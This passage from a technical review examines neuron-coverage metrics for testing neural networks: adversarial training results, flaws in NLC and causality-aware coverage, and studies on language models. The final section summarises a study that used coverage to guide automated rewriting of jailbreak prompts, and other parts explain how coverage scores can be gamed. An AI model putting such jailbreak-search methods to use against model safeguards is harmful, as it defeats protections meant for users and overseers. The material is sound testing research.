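| Fashion-MNIST | Coverage | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
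| CIFAR-10 | Coverage | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

On SVHN, coverage training raised accuracy under PGD from 0.24 to 0.47 without lowering ordinary accuracy. Of the results on attacks, this one best supports claim C, because the coverage-trained network was trained on no extra images. Adversarial training reached 0.88 accuracy under PGD.

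### Would stronger attacks shrink the gain?

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the gain from coverage training on SVHN drops from 0.23 to 0.08, and on the other two datasets it disappears. Coverage training may therefore have made the network harder for PGD to attack without making it much more robust. This can happen when training distorts the gradients that an attack follows, so that the attack misses adversarial examples that still exist.

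There are also signs that PGD wasn't working at full strength. On Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 0.86 on ordinary pictures but 0.91 under PGD. A well-run attack can't raise accuracy, because it can leave alone any picture the network already gets wrong. On SVHN, the single-step FGSM attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.82, while PGD, which takes many steps, only reduced it to 0.88. Piat and colleagues don't give the number of steps or the size of the perturbations.

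A robust network has to withstand whichever attack works best against it, so its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks is a fairer measure. The next table gives that figure for each network, taken from their results. It also includes networks trained on images with random noise and networks trained on images perturbed to maximise coverage.

| Training | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
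| Ordinary | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Coverage as a training goal | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| On images with random noise | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| On images perturbed for coverage | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| On PGD examples | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

By this measure, making coverage a training goal added 0.11 on SVHN and almost nothing on the other two. Stronger attacks could reduce these figures.

Training on images perturbed for coverage did better, and it beat random noise on all three collections. Piat and colleagues describe the two coverage methods as performing similarly, but this one has better results in their table. The benefit might still come from something other than coverage. Perturbations that follow a gradient usually change a network's activations more than random noise of the same size does, so training on them may help regardless of which quantity the gradient is for. Comparing them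 with perturbations designed to change some irrelevant quantity would settle this. Training on PGD examples worked far better than either coverage method.

### Perturbing images for coverage alone

Harel-Canada and colleagues combined coverage with an attack, so their results don't show what a search for coverage would find by itself. The "coverage only" column shows this for Piat and colleagues' metric. The search lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 0.95 on unaltered images to 0.92 on SVHN, from 0.93 to 0.91 on Fashion-MNIST, and from 0.82 to 0.81 on CIFAR-10. Random noise did slightly more damage on the last two, lowering accuracy to 0.88 and 0.80. The search for coverage therefore found very few failures, even though PGD showed that small perturbations could cause failures on most of the images.

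The ordinary SVHN network had an accuracy of 0.90 under PGD with the coverage term, compared with 0.24 under PGD alone. The coverage term had a weight of 100, and any second goal weighted that heavily would probably have weakened the attack. The weaker attack also produced less useful training examples. Networks trained on them had an accuracy of 0.65 under plain PGD on SVHN, compared with 0.88 for networks trained on plain PGD examples.

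Coverage training also made the networks more vulnerable to the coverage-only perturbations, under which they scored 0.76, 0.77 and 0.58, all well below the ordinary networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the coverage-trained network also did worse under random noise (0.82, against 0.88 for the ordinary network).

### Better results on unfamiliar images

The most favorable evidence for training with coverage concerns unfamiliar kinds of image rather than attacks. In *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) reason that some neurons stay inactive throughout training and so never acquire a useful function. If an unfamiliar image later activates one of these neurons, the network may make a mistake, so the researchers try to activate every neuron on at least one training image.

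Their training goal has three parts. The first is the ordinary classification error. The second, the coverage term, rewards the network for increasing the layer-rescaled activations of neurons that no image has yet activated in the current pass through the training data. Once a neuron exceeds the threshold, it drops out of the term until the next pass. The third part applies to augmentation, the adding of altered copies of the training images, and penalises the network if an image and its altered copy would push the weights in different directions.

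Pu and colleagues object to raising neuron coverage blindly, because images of different classes normally activate different neurons. This objection would be serious if every image had to activate every neuron, but Tian and colleagues only need each neuron to activate on at least one image. Their threshold is also very low, at 1% or less of the way from the layer's lowest activation to its highest, so the coverage term mostly affects neurons that hardly respond to anything.

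They tested the method on three kinds of unfamiliar image. Networks trained on MNIST had to classify digits from four other collections, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to classify images with heavy noise, blur, fog or other corruptions. The third test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Networks trained on one style had to classify images in the other three. The table shows average accuracy, which for PACS is averaged over the four training styles. A dash marks a combination with no published result.

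| Training | Digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3% | 56.2% | – |
| With augmentation | 69.4% | 76.6% | 57.4% |
| Augmentation and coverage term | – | 77.8% | 59.8% |
| Augmentation and gradient term | – | 77.6% | 60.9% |
| Augmentation and both terms | 73.4% | 79.2% | 63.8% |

The altered images produced most of the improvement. On the digits, adding copies with light and dark reversed raised accuracy by 20.1 points, and the two extra terms together added 4.0 more. On corrupted CIFAR-10, augmentation added 20.4 points, and the coverage term by itself added 1.2 points.

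The coverage term still helped in every separate test, adding 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on PACS without the gradient term, and 1.6 and 2.9 with it. These comparisons keep the augmentation the same, so they separate the effect of the coverage term from the benefit of more varied data. The gains are small, but this is the best evidence that a coverage goal in training can be useful.

It is less clear that higher coverage caused the gains. Tian and colleagues' result tables don't include the coverage that the trained networks reached, and scaling neurons could also satisfy part of this goal. They explain the gains mainly with pictures of what single neurons respond to. One neuron that was silent after ordinary training on sketches responded to eyes after training with their method, and the network then correctly recognised people in several pictures that the ordinary network had got wrong.

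Any term that stops a network from fitting its training images too closely might have a similar effect. Tian and colleagues tried one alternative, L1 regularisation, which pushes values towards zero instead of raising them. For networks trained on sketches, L1 raised accuracy from 42.8% to 46.1%, compared with 45.6% for the coverage term alone and 53.1% for their full method, which also includes a gradient term. If the L1 run kept the gradient term, it should be compared with the full method, and the gap is good evidence for coverage. If the run left that term out, it should be compared with the coverage term alone, and L1 worked about as well.

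The gains were also smaller for stronger networks. Tian and colleagues trained three networks to label the parts of street scenes from a computer game, then tested them on images of real streets. Their method raised the overlap between the labeled areas and the correct ones from 29.7% to 34.7% for the weakest network, from 33.9% to 35.6% for the next, and from 36.6% to 37.2% for the strongest.

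## Do newer metrics avoid these faults?

In 2023, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology presented two metrics that, unlike older ones, do not score neurons one at a time. Neural coverage (NLC) measures how widely the activations in each layer spread and how strongly neurons vary together. Causality-aware coverage measures how many of the connections between neurons have a detectable effect. Both metrics fix some faults of the older ones, but NLC has new faults that make it easy to raise the score without improving the tests.

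### How NLC works

Yuan and colleagues had three complaints about the older metrics. First, metrics that reduce an activation to "covered" or "not covered" can saturate. On their ResNet, the CIFAR-10 training images alone brought neuron coverage (NC) to 100% at t = 0.2. Second, most metrics have settings that change the result. Third, most ignore how neurons vary together.

NLC's designers turned these complaints into eight requirements. A metric should use exact activations, capture correlations between neurons, and reflect both the shape and the density of the pattern formed by a layer's activations. It should also be able to use the training data, run as matrix operations (which graphics processors handle quickly), update with little computation as inputs arrive, and need no settings. NLC meets all eight, as expected of a metric designed by the people who set the requirements. The requirements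 allow the score to fall when a test is added, and they don't give it a maximum.

For a single neuron, the score is the variance of its activation, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For two neurons, NLC also uses their covariance. For each input, we multiply the two neurons' distances from their own means, then average the products over all inputs. The covariance is positive if the neurons rise and fall together, and negative if one rises as the other falls. For a layer with m neurons,

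layer score = (sum of |covariance of neurons i and j| over every i and j) ÷ m²,

where a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. NLC is the sum of the layer scores.

In the earlier worked example, neuron A had activations of 2.5, 1.6 and 0, and neuron B had activations of 0, 1.2 and 2.6. Their variances are 1.07 and 1.13 and their covariance is −1.09, so a layer with only these two neurons scores (1.07 + 1.13 + 1.09 + 1.09) ÷ 4, or about 1.1. With the same variances but zero covariance, the layer would score 0.55. NLC is therefore higher when one neuron's activation largely determines the other's, which is odd for a measure of how much the tests exercise the network.

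Variance can fall as inputs are added, so Yuan and colleagues update the NLC score only when new inputs raise it. NLC is quick to compute. It took 4.4 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet, compared with 2.3 for NC, 8.3 for KMNC and 432.5 for the distance version of surprise coverage.

### What raises the score

Yuan and colleagues found that KMNC was higher for noisy copies of 100 images than for thousands of different images. NLC did much better on this test. The table shows how much each ImageNet test set added to the training data's score.

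| Test set | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 6,006 | 20,328 | 10,694 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images, same number | 11 | 50 | 86 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images, ten times as many | 113 | 414 | 757 |

Kim and colleagues object that noisy copies can produce varied activations in the network. They compared average activation histograms on CIFAR-10 and found that noisy copies of 100 images from 100 different clusters were about 140 times closer to the full test set than copies of 100 images from a single cluster. But two sets can have similar averages without being equally varied, so it still seems reasonable that NLC scores the real images higher.

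The table also shows that NLC depends on the size of the test set. Using ten times as many noisy copies raised the score by a factor of eight to ten. A larger sample of the same kind of image should have about the same variance, so the increase probably comes from the rule that the score is updated only when it rises. A larger set provides more chances for that to happen.

NLC also rises with failures, but not in proportion to them. Yuan and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which both succeeded more than 98% of the time. On ResNet, NLC was 1.0 for ordinary test images, 2.4 for the Carlini-Wagner examples and 22.9 for the PGD ones. On the other two networks, the PGD score was 5 and 15 times the Carlini-Wagner score. SNAC showed the same pattern with the two versions of BIM, so NLC too seems to depend on how far an attack pushes the activations. Unlike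 SNAC, though, NLC passed the test with harmless perturbations.

### NLC as a guide for generating tests

The best evidence for NLC comes from using it to steer a fuzzer. Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 test images and ran up to 10,000 rounds on ResNet. In each round, the fuzzer picked an image and tried up to 50 alterations, such as rotation, blur or a change of artistic style. It kept the first result that stayed within a limit on pixel changes and raised the metric, and added that image to the pool for later rounds. For comparison, a random search kept the first alteration it tried, without checking either condition.

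| Guide | CIFAR-10 images kept | Share misclassified | ImageNet images kept | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random search) | 10,000 | 47% | 10,000 | 64% |
| NC | 1,817 | 59% | 4,157 | 80% |
| SNAC | 8 | 63% | 10 | 80% |
| Top-k patterns | 9,380 | 64% | 10,000 | 72% |
| NLC | 10,000 | 87% | 10,000 | 99.8% |

The fuzzer guided by KMNC kept no images. Kim and colleagues criticize much of the NLC paper, but they say this experiment was properly designed.

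The random search isn't quite a fair baseline, because it had no limit on pixel changes. On ImageNet, the search guided by top-k patterns is a better baseline. Almost every photograph has its own pattern, so this search kept practically any picture within the limit. It reached 72%, and NLC beat it by 28 percentage points. This result supports claim C for NLC much better than the earlier experiments support it for NC.

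NLC's advantage was smaller in other respects. The wrong answers it found on ImageNet covered 732 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 711 for the pattern-guided search and 595 for the random one. The Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower means more natural, was 98.9 for NLC, 101.1 for the pattern-guided search and 131.9 for the random one. The limit on pixel changes probably explains most of the improvement in naturalness over random search.

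That limit also allows larger changes than it appears to. The published algorithm compares each altered picture with the one it came from, which may also have been altered, so changes can build up over many rounds. Some failures may therefore involve pictures that no longer clearly show the original object. A search guided by the network's confidence in the correct class would have been a useful comparison, since it would target mistakes directly.

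### More tests can lower the score

Kim and colleagues' main objection is that adding tests should never lower coverage. Suppose two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding two more inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5.

The larger test set includes all of the smaller one, and the new inputs might expose failures, but its score is 37.5% lower.

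This would happen often. If n inputs have a standard deviation of σ, a new input lowers the variance when its distance from the mean is less than σ × √((n + 1) ÷ n). Ren and colleagues invert the fraction, which hardly matters for a large test set. If a neuron's activations are bell-shaped, about two thirds of new inputs fall within that distance.

Ignoring such inputs stops the score from falling but makes it depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the rule ignores +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added. A tool that accepts or rejects whole batches also gets 62.5 if it processes all four inputs as one batch, so batch size becomes a hidden setting in a metric that is supposed to have no settings.

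To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times and recalculated NLC each time. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest scores, as a share of the highest.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG-16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These gaps are far too small to explain the differences between real images and noisy copies, but they could easily determine which of two similar test sets scores higher. They also arose by chance, and someone who chose the order deliberately could probably do better than the luckiest of 20 shuffles.

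### How to inflate NLC

A few extreme inputs can raise NLC more than thousands of ordinary ones. The following example is this reference's own. Suppose 1,000 ordinary images give a neuron a mean activation of 0 and a variance of 1. We add ten images that push the activation to +30 or −30, five of each. By the plain formula, the variance becomes

(1,000 × 1 + 10 × 900) ÷ 1,010 = 9.9.

Adding 1% more images has raised the score almost tenfold, whereas adding another 1,000 ordinary images would have left it at about 1. More extreme images raise the score further, because each image's contribution grows with the square of the activation. With activations of ±300, the variance would be 892. SNAC limits this effect because it counts each neuron at most once, however extreme its activation.

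Reordering the tests makes this worse. If one +30 image and one −30 image come first, the score is 900 after two inputs. Every ordinary image would then lower the variance, so the update rule discards all 1,000 of them and the score for the whole test set stays at 900.

A developer can raise NLC, as well as NC, by rescaling neurons in a way that leaves the network's answers unchanged. This works even in ResNet-50, because each convolutional layer's output goes straight into batch normalization, where the developer can cancel the rescaling before the shortcut connections rejoin.

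### A score with no maximum

Branch coverage of 67% for the postage program meant that one of its three branches remained untested, and a tool could show which one. An NLC of 400 doesn't show what remains untested. It might be close to the highest value any useful test set could reach, or only a small fraction of it. Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage criterion should set definite test requirements, so that developers can see how many they have met and decide when to stop, but NLC sets no such requirements.

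Raw NLC values don't have a common scale across networks. The same CIFAR-10 test images increased NLC by 1.03 for ResNet, 404 for VGG-16 and 0.61 for MobileNet-V2, so a target that suited one network would be meaningless for another.

Yuan and colleagues set no maximum for NLC, because nobody can yet eliminate a network's mistakes, and they advise developers to raise it as high as they can. They also suggest that once the variance stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behavior. But the two extreme images above would make the score stop rising immediately, with nearly all of that behavior still untested.

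A maximum alone doesn't settle when to stop testing, since a poor test set can reach the maximum of NC. A metric can also have a maximum without needing settings. Of the metrics for feedforward networks in the table in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, only NBC, SNAC and NLC need no settings. NBC and SNAC can give percentages because they count neurons that pass a limit, whereas NLC measures a continuous spread.

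### One layer supplies most of the score

NLC adds up contributions from every layer, but the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every combination of network and dataset that Kim and colleagues tested. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the last layer supplied 90.9%, the first 6.8%, and the other 52 together about 2.3%. Tests could exercise those 52 layers much more thoroughly without noticeably changing the score.

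The last layer's outputs are the class scores, so NLC mostly measures how much the network's class scores vary. That may be why it guided the fuzzer well, because a search that changes class scores is likely to change some answers. Running the fuzzer with NLC computed on only the last layer, and then on all the other layers, would test this explanation.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the possible defense that deep layers hold the most meaningful features and perhaps deserve the most weight. But Yuan and colleagues set out to capture information from every layer. A tester who cares only about the class scores could measure the variance of those scores directly.

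### Proposed repairs

Kim and colleagues suggest replacing each layer's sum of covariances with the determinant of its covariance matrix, the table of all the variances and covariances. As in geometric diversity, the determinant reflects a volume, in this case the volume over which the activations spread. Unlike NLC, the determinant is low when one neuron nearly duplicates another. For neurons A and B, it is 1.07 × 1.13 − 1.09², or about 0.02. It would be 1.21 if their covariance were zero.

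It also distinguishes layers with equal NLC scores. Kim and colleagues give an example with two layers of three neurons, in which every neuron has a variance of 4. In one layer, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, and so do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third are related, with a covariance of 2. Both layers have an NLC score of 16 ÷ 9, or 1.78, but the determinants of their covariance matrices are 56 and 48.

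Kim and colleagues admit that the determinant doesn't fix NLC's basic faults. For a single neuron it is the variance, so it still falls from 100 to 62.5 in their example, and it has no maximum. It also takes longer to compute. They don't mention that it is zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, or when any neuron's activation never changes. One permanently inactive neuron would therefore make its whole layer's score zero.

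They also consider two simpler replacements for the determinant. The trace adds up the variances and ignores the covariances, and the spectral norm measures only the spread in the widest direction. Both take less computation but discard more information.

Reporting a separate score for each layer would keep the last layer from dominating the result. A developer could then see that a test set barely exercises the middle of the network. But there may no longer be a clear way to rank two test sets, since each can score higher on some layers. The separate scores would also still depend on the order of the inputs and have no maximum.

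Kim and colleagues mention measures of volume as a way to keep the score continuous while ensuring that it never falls. For one neuron, such a measure could be the distance between its lowest and highest activations. In their example, that distance is 20 with the first two inputs and still 20 with all four, in any order. But a single extreme input would inflate this distance, so the easiest way of gaming NLC would still work.

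Another option is to divide the continuous scale into sections and cap it, as surprise coverage does. This gives a percentage that can't fall and doesn't depend on order, but someone has to choose the sections and the cap. That choice can matter a lot, as Chen and colleagues' results for ResNet-20 showed.

Finally, Kim and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate metrics using deliberately damaged networks. They made 101 such networks to compare perturbed and unperturbed test sets, which exposed 46 and 44 of them respectively. A good metric should give higher scores to test sets that expose more of the damaged networks. Researchers then don't have to assume in advance which test set is better. But the damage imitates developers' mistakes, so success on this test would reveal little about attacks. Kim and colleagues also say that there is still no comprehensive collection of real faults.

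They also suggest building a sequence of test sets, each containing the previous one, and checking how strongly a metric responds as the sets get better at exposing faults. Each set would be larger than the last, so a metric that only counted inputs would pass.

### Causality-aware coverage

Ji, Ma and Yuan (2023), in *CC*, had a different complaint. Existing metrics don't capture how one neuron influences the neurons after it. A plain correlation can't show this either, because two neurons may rise together only because a third drives both. Their metric therefore tries to separate the effect of each connection from the effects of its neighbors. Ren and colleagues describe the calculation as follows:

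1. Take the network's structure as a reference graph, with an arrow for each connection from a neuron to one in the next layer. To save time, use only a few layers. Three are enough, according to the original work.
2. Run the test set and record the activations.
3. For each arrow from x to y, find the other neurons v₁, v₂ and so on that also feed y. Calculate each one's covariance with x, ignoring signs, as a share of the total. Call these shares α₁, α₂ and so on.
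4. Shrink each of the other neurons by its share, so that vᵢ becomes (1 − αᵢ) × vᵢ, and recalculate y.
5. Test statistically whether the new y still depends on x. If it does, the test set has recovered the arrow.

Coverage is the number of recovered arrows divided by the number in the reference graph.

Suppose y = x + v₁ + v₂, and the covariances of v₁ and v₂ with x are 3 and 1, so their shares are 75% and 25%. On an input where x = 1, v₁ = 4 and v₂ = 2, the original y is 7. The method shrinks v₁, the neuron with the larger covariance with x, by 75% to 1. It shrinks v₂ by 25% to 1.5, so the new y is 3.5.

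This correction gets weaker in wide layers because the shares always add up to 100%. If 1,000 other neurons are equally related to x, the correction shrinks each one by only 0.1%, so almost all of their combined influence remains. A recovered arrow is then weak evidence that x itself affects y.

Descriptions of the metric also differ. Ji's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, says it measures how well tests exercise the causal relations among neurons, which fits the steps above. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* says it examines which relations testing can falsify, which sounds more like the opposite.

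Causality-aware coverage avoids two of NLC's faults. It is a percentage, and the order of the inputs doesn't matter because it uses the whole test set at once. But it has settings, including the choice of layers and statistical test, and adding inputs could still lower it. With an ordinary test of correlation, for example, a correlation of 0.5 over 20 inputs is significant at the 5% level. If 20 more inputs dilute it to 0.25, it is no longer significant, and the metric loses an arrow it had already counted.

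As with NC, a developer could also raise the percentage by deleting parts of the network that no test can cover, in this case connections whose weight is zero.

Ji and colleagues report that their metric outperformed earlier ones on ordinary inputs, adversarial examples and inputs that trigger a backdoor, with a moderate amount of computation. Ren and colleagues independently tested the metric on language models instead of image classifiers. Sets of 5,000 ordinary texts covered only about 1% to 3% of the connections, so the metric was far from saturated.

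They then added either harmlessly altered texts or adversarial ones. Across three kinds of language model, the harmless texts raised causality-aware coverage by 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points, and the adversarial texts raised it by 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6. The difference was statistically significant each time. SNAC also rose significantly more with adversarial texts each time, but both kinds of text raised it by nearly the same amount, about 20 points. Relative to its total rise, causality-aware coverage therefore responded more specifically to mistakes than SNAC did, most clearly in the first kind of model.

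Causality-aware coverage had no such advantage in measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared sets of varied texts with sets of altered copies of a few texts, and sets from two classes with sets from one. They report that the metric ranked the sets correctly every time, but so did NBC and SNAC, which are five years older and much simpler to calculate.

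## What does coverage show for language models?

Most of the evidence on coverage metrics comes from image classifiers. Since 2024, several teams have applied the metrics to language models. Coverage rises with new or unusual inputs, as it does for image classifiers, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

### What counts as a neuron

Almost all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and another set of weights combines their outputs.

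Before measuring coverage, a tester has to decide which of these numbers count as neurons. In each block, Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the heads, the combined attention output, the inner activations of the feed-forward layer, and that layer's final output. They leave out the intermediate values each head uses to calculate its output. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead reports separate results for attention and feed-forward layers, and the two are very different. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts feed-forward neurons one by one but describes each head's whole output by four statistics, including its mean and variance.

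A neuron in a transformer also has a separate activation for every token, so the tester needs a rule for combining these activations. Suppose a text has four tokens and we look at two neurons.

| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 2, neuron coverage (NC) is 0% if we average activations over the tokens, 50% if we use the last token, and 100% if an activation above the threshold on one token is enough.

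Researchers use each of these rules. Ren and colleagues average a neuron's responses over the input tokens. Zhou and colleagues use only the last token of the prompt, because in the models they tested it is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. Xie and colleagues' simplest neuron metric counts a neuron as covered if it passes the threshold at any step while the model writes its answer. Longer answers therefore have more chances to cover neurons, as longer attempts did in the Mountain Car experiment. Averaging can instead miss a neuron that responds strongly to only one word in a 100-word text.

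By this reference's own calculation, rescaling can change a transformer's NC without changing its answers, as in ReLU networks. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of quantities called values. Doubling the weights and biases that produce the values doubles the head's output, and halving the weights that multiply that output when the heads are combined cancels the change.

### Harmless and adversarial texts

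Ren and colleagues ran the comparison that the DeepGauge experiment lacked. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class, and made two kinds of altered copy. The adversarial copies came from standard attacks that change letters or words until the model's answer changes. The harmless copies had similar changes but kept the original answer. In the paper's example, misspelling "medicine" changes the answer but misspelling "how" does not. Adding either kind of copy doubles the test set, so a difference in coverage between the two enlarged sets can't come from the number of texts.

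The study lists six models, ranging from 12 million to 7 billion parameters (the weights and biases that training adjusts). BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoder-only models, which turn a text into a representation that a classifier can use. GPT-2 and LLaMA are decoder-only models, which write one token at a time, as chatbots do. T5 has both an encoder and a decoder. The classification tasks were to identify news topics, judge film reviews, recognise questions with the same meaning, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. The study also covered translation and summarisation.

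The seven metrics were NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, causality-aware coverage and two versions of NLC, one of which updates only when the score rises. NC and KMNC each had three settings, so there were 11 measurements per type of model. The table shows the rise in percentage points for some of them.

| Metric | Decoder-only: harmless | Decoder-only: adversarial | Encoder-only: harmless | Encoder-only: adversarial | Encoder-decoder: harmless | Encoder-decoder: adversarial |
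|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, t = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |

In decoder-only models, NBC, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose by 0.221 with adversarial texts and 0.216 with harmless ones. Harmless texts therefore produced a rise about 98% as large as the one people might have attributed to the model's mistakes. In the encoder-decoder model, harmless texts raised NBC more than adversarial ones did.

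NC at t = 0.75 was much more sensitive to mistakes in decoder-only models, where adversarial texts raised it by more than twice as much as harmless ones. In the other two types of model, the two increases differed by only 0.2 points.

Ren and colleagues repeated each comparison on five subsamples and tested whether adversarial texts raised coverage more. They give no result for seven of the 33 combinations of metric, setting and model type, because coverage was already saturated. Sixteen of the other 26 were significant at the 5% level. The difference was significant for all three types of model with NC at t = 0.75, KMNC with k = 100, SNAC and causality-aware coverage, for two types with NBC, and for none with either version of NLC. This is decent evidence that most of these metrics respond to something besides the perturbation. But a difference of half a point can be significant if it appears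 in every subsample, and would still be too small to help a tester find mistakes.

For NBC in the encoder-decoder model, adversarial texts raised coverage less on average, but the test for whether they raised it more gave a p-value of 0.064, close to significance. These results are hard to reconcile and may come from different runs.

The paper also gives two different averages for the extra rise from adversarial texts, 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the discussion of the results. The second is based on total rises of 2.849 and 2.757 across the 33 combinations. The entries in the results table add up to only 1.596 and 1.520, which gives an average extra rise of 0.23 percentage points. By the table's figures, harmless texts produced about 95% of the total rise.

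The number of texts may explain nearly all of the rise in SNAC. SNAC was already between 45% and 50% for the original classification texts, and rose to between 62% and 70% after Ren and colleagues added adversarial ones. If they had measured the neurons' ranges on only 5,000 texts, a sample size they mention using in the study, the earlier formula for ordinary inputs would predict 50% for 5,000 test texts and 67% for 10,000. These predictions are close to the measured values, although the formula assumes independent texts and the adversarial texts are altered copies of the originals.

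The metrics may have done poorly because averaging over tokens hid the effect of mistakes. Ren and colleagues recommend trying particular tokens and layers in future work. Until someone repeats the comparison that way, their result is evidence against the metrics as they calculated them, but not against every possible use of activations.

### Variety and class balance

Coverage did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with an equally large set made by altering a small subset of them, and with a larger set made the same way. They expected the different texts to have the highest coverage and the smaller altered set the lowest. Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Most of the exceptions involved NLC, or NC at low thresholds, where coverage was close to 100% for every set.

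Part of this ordering reflects only size, because the larger set of altered copies should score higher than the smaller one on any metric that counts covered items. The more useful result is that 5,000 different texts usually had higher coverage than a larger number of altered copies.

The class-balance test compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split between two classes. Coverage rose at each step in 30 of 33 cases. In the LLaMA model, adding a second class raised SNAC more than adding texts did. Doubling the number of texts raised it from 29.1% to 32.7%, and replacing half of the larger set with texts from a second class raised it to 45.1%.

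Of the 33 results for two classes, 29 match the results for the full test sets to three decimal places, even though the full sets for two of the four tasks had three or four classes. The match would make sense if this experiment used only the two-class tasks, but the paper doesn't say so.

Xie and colleagues found a similar effect in chat models. They made test sets of 1,000 questions by altering 100 starting questions drawn from one, two, three or all categories of TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. On LLaMA2-7B, all nine of their metrics rose each time they added categories. The share of feed-forward neurons that ranked among the most active in their layer rose from 18.8% with one category to 32.1% with all categories. Their simplest neuron metric, which had less room to rise, went from 90.8% to 99.6%.

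However, the result depends on the kind of variety. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made sets of 100 harmful prompts covering two, five or ten kinds of harm. They measured five older metrics: NC, top-k neuron coverage, top-k patterns, NLC and TensorFuzz coverage, which counts clusters of similar activations. Compared with the set covering two kinds, the metrics were on average 3.9% lower with five kinds and 1.1% higher with ten.

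One explanation is that Ren and colleagues had trained their classifiers to separate the classes they counted, so texts from different classes should activate different neurons. Nobody had trained Wei and colleagues' chat models to sort harmful prompts into the benchmark's categories. The two studies also used different metrics, so this explanation is a guess.

### Searching for failures

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for mistakes. They started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided search kept any text that raised coverage and altered it further.

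| Search | Texts that changed the answer, out of 10,000 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,589 | – |
| Guided by NC | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Guided by SNAC | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Guided by NBC | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Guiding the search with all three metrics raised the success rate from 15.89% to 20.45%. That is a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more failures found. The abstract gives the improvement as 4.56%, but the introduction gives it as 3.35%, which none of the results tables supports. NC alone found only 15 more failures than the random search, which could easily be chance.

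The random search altered only the original texts, whereas the guided searches could alter the same text repeatedly. Some of the gain may therefore come from accumulated changes. A search that keeps a text when any of three metrics rises will keep more texts than one using a single metric, which would help explain why the combination did best. After enough changes, the correct answer may also have changed, in which case the model hasn't made a mistake. A fair control would keep as many texts for further changes as the guided search, but choose them at random.

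Xie and colleagues' random search comes closer to this, because it keeps or discards each new prompt at random. They altered questions and incomplete texts by replacing, deleting, inserting or swapping words, or by adding punctuation, and counted untruthful or toxic responses as failures. On LLaMA2-7B, the searches guided by their metrics averaged a 76% success rate, while the random search and two versions of an existing attack averaged 57%. On Vicuna, another chat model, the averages were 49% and 43%.

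The LLaMA2-7B result is some of the better evidence for claim C. But deleting or swapping words can make a question impossible to answer, and Xie and colleagues didn't compare failures with harmless changes. A metric that counts neurons active at any step could also steer the search towards long answers, which have more opportunities to include a false statement.

Zhou and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They had another language model rewrite five starting prompts over five rounds. After each round, they chose the rewritten prompt that raised coverage most as the starting point for the next. In a comparison run, they chose one at random. By the fifth round, there were 32 successful prompts with coverage guidance and 12 without it.

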